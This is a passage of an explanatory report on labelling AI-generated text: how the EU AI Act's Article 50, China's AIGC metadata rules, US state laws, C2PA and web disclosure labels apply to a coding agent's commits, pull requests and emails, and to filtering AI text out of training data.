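The guidelines discuss source code and agents' emails, but their paragraphs on agents, marking and code mention neither commit messages nor pull requests. The table applies the rules to four pieces of work that Priya's agent might produce for her firm. The answers for the commit and the pull request are interpretations that a court or authority could reject.

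| Piece of work | Must the agent disclose itself? | Must the provider mark the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit made through Priya's account | Probably not | Not the code; the message is unclear |
| Pull request description that the agent posts | Probably, if it also deals with reviewers | Probably, if it is long enough |
| Email the agent sends unread | Yes | Yes, if it is long enough |
| Email that Priya reviews and sends | No | Yes, if it is long enough |

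**The commit.** While the agent works, it interacts with Priya, who knows what it is. A commit doesn't start a conversation with Tom, so Article 50(1) probably doesn't apply. Article 50(2) excludes the source code and its comments. The commit message is harder to classify. Paragraph 68 also mentions "contextual information" that forms an integral part of the source code, and a provider could argue that this covers the message, since Git stores the two together. But the program runs the same without the message, and people write messages for other people to read. The second argument seems stronger, but the classification rarely matters in practice. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, roughly 100 tokens, so most messages would be too short for a watermark under the code of practice.

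The rules don't appear to require the co-author line that Claude Code adds. If Anthropic turned that line off by default, the company would still have to watermark long texts, but Tom would lose the only label he can see.

A pull request description is ordinary prose for human readers, even when it is about code, so the exclusion for code probably doesn't cover it. Whether the agent must disclose that it is an AI depends on whether it interacts with Tom. If it opens the request, reads his comments and answers them, he is dealing directly with an AI. The Commission names coding agents among the systems covered when they can interact with people. The "Generated with Claude Code" line in the description would then help meet the disclosure requirement, and Priya's account would show on whose behalf the agent was acting.

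But Priya can remove that line with one setting. The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the provider, and under paragraph 11, people should be informed consistently, whoever is using the system. The setting looks risky for Anthropic if the agent keeps talking to reviewers without the label, but it is harmless if Priya reads everything and posts it herself. Claude Code can't always detect which she is doing, and the guidelines don't address such settings. The safest design would keep the label on whenever the agent posts without approval, and let people remove it only from text they submit themselves.

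The unread email is the clearest case because paragraph 36 describes it almost exactly. The agent must disclose that it's an AI and that it acts for Priya. Its two sentences about the invoice are far too short for a watermark, so the visible notice is the only label Lena gets. An AI-written email of 300 words would need a watermark. Most emails use HTML, the format of web pages, and the code counts text inside HTML files as containerised. But its definitions don't mention email, so it is unclear whether a long email also needs signed metadata.

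Article 50(1) less clearly covers a message that nobody can answer, such as a delivery notice from a no-reply address, because the article requires a capacity for exchange. An agent that writes a personal sales pitch to 500 people and waits for replies clearly has that capacity.

**The reviewed email.** If Priya reads the draft, checks it against the invoice and sends it, Lena is corresponding with Priya. The email needs no visible label, and the provider's only duty is to watermark the text if it is long enough. Lena would need a detector to find the watermark, and she would have no reason to look. The same applies to Feng, who revises AI-drafted English before sending it to IETF mailing lists. If the AI only translated Feng's own text, no watermark would be required, but drafting new text goes beyond translation.

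It is unclear what "properly reviewed" means for emails, because paragraph 134 defines review for published text and the Commission doesn't say that the same test applies to emails. Somebody who approves forty drafts in ten minutes has probably not met any sensible standard. Approval alone may not be enough either, because the guidelines refer to people who both review and send a message. In the AI Village, staff now approve an agent's message to a stranger and the agent then sends it. Under the Commission's wording, that agent should still disclose that it is an AI.

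Lena can't see any of this. The same two sentences need a notice if nobody read them first, but not if Priya did.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, but they got no extra time to disclose that an agent is an AI. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) confirms that the extension has ended. Text published before August needs no label, but paragraph 154 of the guidelines requires one on text that an AI wrote before August and a deployer published afterwards, if Article 50(4) covers it.

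The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a small firm with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. Anyone can complain to an authority, so a recipient like Lena could report an email herself.

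By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, up from about 190 at the end of July. The European Commission (2026) lists 103 signatories for the providers' section and 219 for the deployers' section, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose tools produce most of the labelled commits, have signed the providers' section. Authorities concentrate on whether signatories follow the code and may take their efforts into account when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way, and can expect more requests for information.

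The code covers the marks and the labels on published text, but not the duty to disclose an agent in conversation. Providers choose their own wording for that disclosure, so a mail program has no standard label to filter on. An authority can test whether a product discloses itself by setting up the agent and having it write to a volunteer. Checking whether a firm's staff read the thousands of emails they sent is much harder, and would probably require the firm's own records. It is too early to judge how strictly the authorities will enforce these rules.

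The rules put few duties on anyone who passes text on. Paragraph 16 only encourages platforms and other intermediaries to preserve marks and labels, whereas China's rules impose duties on platforms. A website that strips the metadata from an uploaded report therefore does not break Article 50 if it had no role in producing the text.

### State laws in the United States

California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio but not in text, so an agent's emails and commit messages don't need them. The act covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day Article 50 starts to apply. An older California law, passed in 2018, does cover text. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity to sell them something or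 influence their vote, and a clear disclosure is a defence. But it concerns public-facing websites and apps, so it may not cover private email, and it applies only if there is intent to deceive. Utah requires businesses in some circumstances to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. Under these laws, Priya's agent could probably answer a customer in San Francisco about a wrong invoice without a label, but the same email to a customer in Paris would need one.

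## Labels in files and web pages: China's metadata rule and filters for search and training data

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's. Unlike the EU's, they require websites to check uploaded work for a mark and tell readers the result.

Four government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced the rules in March 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the technical details. The rules and the standard both took effect on September 1, 2025.

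### What the AI service must add

AGORA's English translation of the rules, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), describes one label that people can see and another stored inside the file. Article 4 requires services that might mislead the public to add the visible label. The standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), includes AI chat and AI writing among these services.

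On text, the visible label can be a phrase or a small corner mark. A phrase must include "AI", or the Chinese for it, and a word meaning "generated" or "synthesised", while a corner mark needs only "AI". One label is enough for a text of any length, and it can go at the start, the end or a suitable point in the middle. It must be legible, but the standard sets no minimum size, whereas the lettering on a picture must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the picture's shortest side.

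A chat service may instead display a notice beside its answers or at the edge of the window. A saved answer would not include that notice, so Article 4 also requires a visible label in any file that the service lets people download, copy or export.

Article 5 requires a record in the file's metadata. The standard gives the exact format, which for a report that Priya gets from a Chinese AI service might look like this (the values are invented):

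```
{"AIGC": {"Label": "1",
          "ContentProducer": "ExampleAI",
          "ProduceID": "20261203-0417",
          "ReservedCode1": "",
          "ContentPropagator": "ExampleAI",
          "PropagateID": "20261203-0417",
          "ReservedCode2": ""}}
```

"AIGC" stands for AI-generated content. A Label of 1 means an AI made the content, 2 means it possibly did, and 3 means somebody suspects it did. The next two fields give the service that produced the content and the number that service assigned to it. The "propagator" is the platform that distributes the file. Until a platform distributes it, the two propagator fields repeat the producer's values.

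The record identifies the service but doesn't mention Priya. The number is unique to her report, so the service could presumably use it to trace the report to her, if it still had her request on file.

The record is also easy to fake. A service may use the first reserved field for a code that protects against tampering, but the standard doesn't require it. In the standard's example, the service signs the metadata and puts the signature in that field. Unless the signature also covers the report's text, somebody could copy a genuine record into a different file and it would still pass the check.

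The standard's sample records are for pictures, sound and video. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, adopted a separate guide for text files on 28 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text Content*. Companies had four days before the rules took effect, although TC260 had consulted on the guide in June and July. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reports that it was one of six guides, which also cover metadata security and ways to detect AI content.

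Unlike the EU's guidelines, China's rules and standard don't exclude source code. The definition of AI-generated content covers text and "other information", so it could include code. But the rules describe metadata as information in a file's header, which ordinary source files don't have. Neither document mentions commits. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service to the public, so the rules probably don't cover an agent that Priya's firm built only for its own staff.

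### What a platform does with an upload

Article 6 requires platforms to check the metadata of uploaded content and put a notice beside it, worded according to the evidence.

| What the platform finds | What it tells readers |
|---|---|
| A record in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No record, but the uploader declares AI use | It may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

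The platform then adds its own name and number to the metadata. The standard allows only one AIGC record per file, so the next platform should find a single record that lists both the producer and an earlier distributor.

Under these grades, metadata counts as stronger evidence than an uploader's declaration or a visible label. If Priya uploads a report with no metadata record and declares that an AI wrote it, the platform tells readers only that it might be AI-made. If she declares nothing but the words "AI-generated" are still at the top of the first page, the platform has to describe it as suspected. Yet a file with a forged record is classed as confirmed. This order makes sense if services sign their records and platforms check the signatures. Otherwise, the uploader's admission is better evidence than an unsigned field that anyone could have written.

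Priya must also declare AI content when she publishes it (Article 10), and platforms must give her a way to do so. The same article prohibits anyone from "maliciously" deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing labels, and from providing tools for doing so. The ban doesn't cover the most common way for labels to disappear, which is saving a file in another format, because that isn't malicious.

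### Unlabelled copies and enforcement

Article 9 lets a service provide a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The service must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. This is more practical than a flat ban, because a company might want to check, rewrite and label an AI-drafted report in its own way. The exemption covers only visible labels, so the file should still contain the metadata record.

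However, that record is then the only label on the report. If the record is lost and somebody publishes the report a year later, the log that would have shown where the report came from may already be gone.

The agencies responsible for the internet, telecommunications, policing and broadcasting handle violations under existing laws (Article 13); the rules set no fines of their own. App stores must ask developers whether their app offers generative AI and, if so, check their labelling documents (Article 7). Services must also submit such documents when they register an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment (Article 12).

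These checks can establish that a company has a labelling system, but not how often it works. An industry standard from August 2025, CFEII's *Labeling management capability requirements for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), includes a sample method for scoring how well a company manages labels, but this too assesses the company and doesn't count labelled files. A more direct test would be to get the same report from several AI services, examine each downloaded file, upload it to the main platforms and note what readers see. Repeating the test with the metadata deleted would show whether platforms check for anything else.

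### One report in four copies

Suppose Priya downloads her report as a Word file with "AI-generated" on the first line. She saves it as a PDF for the accounts department. Tom copies all the text into a plain-text file, and later pastes one paragraph from the middle into an email.

| Copy | Visible label | AIGC record | Watermark, if the service adds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word file | Present | Present | Present |
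| PDF that Priya makes from it | Present | Depends on the program | Present |
| Plain text | Present, as ordinary words | Lost | Present |
| One pasted paragraph | Lost | Lost | Probably too short to detect |

The PDF may lose the record because the program creates a new file with its own metadata. Programs often copy common properties, such as the title, but may leave out a field they don't support. If Priya downloads the PDF from the AI service instead, the service has to put both labels in it.

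Plain text can't hold metadata, so the record is always lost at that step. The visible phrase remains because it is part of the text, but a corner mark becomes two stray letters next to a word, which a reader could easily mistake for a typo.

A pasted paragraph is the hardest copy to label, because only a watermark could stay with the text. China's rules, unlike the EU's code of practice, go no further than encouraging watermarks.

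Labels can also outlast the text they describe. If Priya deletes everything in the Word file and types her own report, the file's record still has a Label of 1, because editing the text doesn't change the record. A platform that followed the rules would then tell readers that an AI had written her report.

### Invisible characters in plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a technical standard for signed records of where content came from, has tried to make metadata survive copying by storing it in characters that readers can't see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every letter and symbol, includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally alter the appearance of the character before them. Constable and Hadley (2026) explain in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that C2PA uses each selector to represent a different byte value,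 so a string of them can encode a whole record. Because the selectors are characters, copying the text copies them too.

Constable and Hadley object that this breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. Unicode's technical committee had already considered a proposal for two characters to mark AI text, and generally agreed with reviewers that this kind of information belongs outside the characters. Unicode has dropped similar ideas before, including invisible tags for the language of a text, because they can interfere with searching and display. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's version is unlikely to cause those problems.

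The method has practical limits too. A 5,000-byte record (an invented but plausible size) would add 5,000 invisible characters to a report that might have only 3,000 visible ones. A web form with a 4,000-character limit would reject the report or cut it short, and the person pasting it wouldn't understand why. Tom would lose the record anyway when he copied a single paragraph, since the invisible characters sit together in one place. Even if he copied them too, the record would no longer match, because it is tied to the exact original text.

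C2PA advises using this method only where nothing else is feasible, according to the Docs.rs documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a program that implements it. For source code, the coalition has a different method that puts the record in a comment in the file. Such a comment would survive a squash merge, unlike git notes. But changing any line would break the match between the record and the code, so the comment could only confirm an agent's unedited output.

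### Labels for web pages

Three kinds of label would let the author of a web page tell software that the page contains AI content. The server sends the first kind ahead of the page. The second is part of the page's HTML, the code that describes its contents. The third uses vocabulary that news organisations first developed for pictures.

Abaris designed the server's version, the AI-Disclosure header. It has four levels: no AI, human work that an AI modified, AI work that a human reviewed or edited, and work with little or no human involvement. It can also give the model and the reviewer. Suppose Priya's firm publishes the sales-tax article that its agent wrote and she checked. The server could send:

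```
AI-Disclosure: mode=ai-originated, reviewed-by="Priya Nair"
```

The header describes everything the server sends in one response, so the firm couldn't use it to label only an AI summary beside an article that Priya wrote herself. The header is also easily lost when a reader saves a copy of the page, because it is separate from the page. Abaris calls it trivial to fake and says programs shouldn't base security decisions on it. Readers can't infer anything about AI use from a missing header.

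The draft's only example separates entries with semicolons, but the underlying format requires commas. A strict program would read the model and the reviewer as details of the first entry rather than as separate entries. The mistake would be easy to fix, but Abaris's version of January 2026 expired in August.

David Weekly, a technologist, proposed a label for parts of a page. Weekly (2026) describes an HTML attribute, a short setting that a web author can attach to any element, such as a paragraph or a sidebar:

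```
<article ai-disclosure="none"> Priya's own article </article>
<aside ai-disclosure="ai-generated"> A summary by the agent </aside>
```

The other values are "ai-assisted" and "autonomous", which is for content without human oversight. Weekly asked the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Safari for their views and presented the idea in March 2026 to a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web.

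The minutes of W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026) record several problems. One participant pointed out that `ai-disclosure="none"` sounds as if the author is refusing to disclose anything. Janina Sajka worried about the picture descriptions that AI tools now write for blind readers, which can be dangerously inaccurate in teaching materials. HTML stores those descriptions in an attribute, which another attribute can't label.

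Weekly agreed that the line between "assisted" and "generated" was probably the fuzziest part. It might depend on who wrote the first draft, but someone who uses an AI to turn a page of rough notes into an article could reasonably claim that the notes were a first draft. He also expected all web content to involve some AI assistance within a few years. If he is right, readers will soon learn very little from an "ai-assisted" label, just as they would from an Assisted-by tag on every kernel patch.

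The chair, Fabien Gandon, asked why anyone would use the attribute, since many well-designed labels for web pages had failed because websites had no reason to adopt them. Weekly suggested trust, legal pressure and perhaps a higher place in search results, but none of these incentives was available. Gandon noted that PICS, an early system of content ratings, had spread further than P3P, a similar system for privacy policies, because search services gave websites a reason to use PICS. The lack of an incentive is the most serious objection, because a label only saves readers time if many websites use it and a browser displays it.

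A W3C community group is now working on the idea, partly to help websites comply with the EU's Article 50. It held its first call in May 2026. W3C says that hosting the group doesn't imply endorsement (*AI Content Disclosure Community Group*). Terence Eden, a web developer who compared several ways of marking AI text, thought the attribute was well designed but had seen little public progress on it (*Metadata for AI Generated Outputs*).

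The news industry's vocabulary is further along. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) maintains a list of "digital source types", including one for media created with generative AI and another for media that combines AI output with other material. Schema.org, a shared set of terms for describing web pages to search engines, has adopted the list. One of Eden's readers already uses three of the codes on a personal blog to distinguish posts written by a human, with AI and by AI.

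Few others do. According to schema.org's page for the list, *IPTCDigitalSourceEnumeration*, fewer than 1,000 internet domains were using it in July 2026. That figure counts websites, so one large site could have labelled millions of pages, but it is still tiny for the whole web. It also leaves out codes inside image files, where IPTC mainly intended them to be used.

| Label | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
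|---|---|---|
| AI-Disclosure header | Everything in one response | Expired individual draft |
| `ai-disclosure` attribute | Any element of a page | Under discussion in a W3C community group |
| IPTC source type in page markup | The item it describes | Published, on fewer than 1,000 domains |

### Who reads the labels

The best-established use is for pictures. According to IPTC, Google displays the IPTC code in search results through its "About this image" feature. IPTC's *Google reminds publishers and merchants not to strip metadata from images* reports that Google also tells shops that list products on Google not to remove the code from AI-generated images. Wikimedia's *We should extract Iptc4xmpExt:DigitalSourceType from image metadata* is a developer's request for the software behind Wikipedia to read the code, so that people could see where an image came from. The developers have marked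 the request as resolved.

Under China's guide for image files, the record goes in XMP, a common metadata format that also holds the IPTC code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*. The two labels have different names, so a program that looks only for the IPTC code would miss an image that had only the Chinese record.

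Google's policy on text depends mainly on whether a page is useful. In its guidance for website owners, Google accepts AI as a tool for researching a subject or organising original material, but warns that using it to produce many pages "without adding value for users" may break the rule against "scaled content abuse". Priya's reviewed article on sales tax should be safe with or without a label, but 10,000 near-identical articles about tax in different towns could break the rule even if they were labelled.

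That gives honest websites little reason to label text. A dishonest one that publishes 10,000 poor articles for the advertising income has a reason not to, since declaring that an AI wrote them would help Google find them. *Google Adds AI Content Labels To Structured Data And Quietly Redefines Trust*, by the marketing agency SEO Sherpa, reports that Google now accepts a digital source type in the hidden descriptions that websites supply. The agency expects such labels to build trust but points out that they don't change how a page looks, so readers wouldn't see the label unless Google chose to display it.

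The newer Content-Usage header is easy to confuse with AI-Disclosure. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) describes this header, which lets a website ask AI companies not to train on its content. An IETF working group is developing it, so it has more support than Abaris's individual draft. It records what the owner permits but not who wrote the page, so a novelist and a content farm that both refuse AI training would send the same line.

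### Why an AI developer might filter

Eden gives the usual reason for keeping AI text out of training data, that training on it leads to "model collapse", but cites no evidence. The claim is too strong as stated, though the underlying problem is real.

Suppose one human-written page in 1,000 contains an unusual expression, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new pages. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. In that case, a model trained only on those pages would never see the expression, and no later model in the chain could recover it. Real training sets are far larger, so only much rarer expressions would disappear so quickly, but a model that slightly favours common phrases would speed up the loss.

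The argument depends on each model's output replacing the human text. If developers keep the original pages and add AI ones, the expression stays in the training data, although it becomes rarer. Developers also deliberately train on selected AI text, for example to teach a small model to imitate a larger one. Models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web, so developers have evidently managed the problem so far. The stronger reasons to filter are that pages made in bulk repeat one another, and that an invented fact can look well established when many of them copy it.

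### What a filter removes

Suppose 40 of 100 pages on a subject are AI-made, and 4 of those 40 are labelled. A filter that removes every labelled page leaves 96 pages, of which 36 are AI-made, so the AI share falls from 40 per cent to 37.5 per cent.

More generally, if *a* is the share of pages that are AI-made and *r* is the share of those that have a label, the AI share after filtering is

*a*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *ar*).

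| AI-made pages with a label | Pages left | AI-made pages left | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 | 36 | 37.5% |
| 50% | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 90% | 64 | 4 | 6.25% |

Of the 40 AI pages, 25 would need a label to halve the AI share from 40 to 20 per cent. Voluntary labels are unlikely to reach that level while websites have little reason to add them.

False labels can cancel the benefit. If a careless publishing tool also labels 6 of the 60 human pages, the filter removes 10 pages, a tenth of the data. Of the 90 pages left, 36 are AI-made, which is 40 per cent, the same share as before filtering.

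The 4 pages that the filter removes may also be better than average. A site that labels its AI articles probably takes some care over them, whereas people who produce pages in bulk have good reason not to label them. A developer who wants less low-quality text would do better to remove duplicates and judge pages by their quality. One who needs text that is certainly human could use only pages from before chatbots became common, but would lose everything written since.

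AI companies disclose little about how they choose their training data, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company reads labels at all.

### Commit trailers in training data for code

Collections of program files don't include co-author trailers, because trailers are part of commit messages. If a developer downloads only the latest version of the firm's invoice program, nothing in the tax file shows that Claude Code wrote some of it. Where commit messages are available, trailers look like a more promising filter, because coding tools add them automatically in a fixed format.

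To use the trailers, the developer needs each project's full history and must run git blame to connect every line to its commit. Suppose the tax file has 400 lines and 74 of them come from labelled commits. Deleting those lines leaves a broken program, which is poor training material, and deleting the whole file loses the other 326 lines. The developer could accept files up to some limit, such as 10 per cent labelled lines. But a squash merge can push a file over the limit by attributing everybody's work to one labelled commit, or hide the agent's part by dropping the trailer.

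Trailers work better when the training data consists of commits, for example when teaching a model to write a change from its description, because a filter can drop each labelled commit entirely. In the package scan, this would have removed about one in twenty commits from the latest months and left all the undeclared AI work.

Researchers have used the same labels to collect agents' output, as Horikawa and colleagues did to test their detectors. Missing labels do less harm here than they do to a filter. A collector who finds 4 labelled pages out of 40 has 4 examples that agents probably produced, and can find more by searching more of the web.

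The examples may still be unrepresentative. A collection of labelled commits contains a lot of Claude Code's work and very little of Codex's from the period when Codex left no label. A model trained on it to recognise or imitate AI code in general would mostly learn how Claude Code writes when users leave the default settings on.
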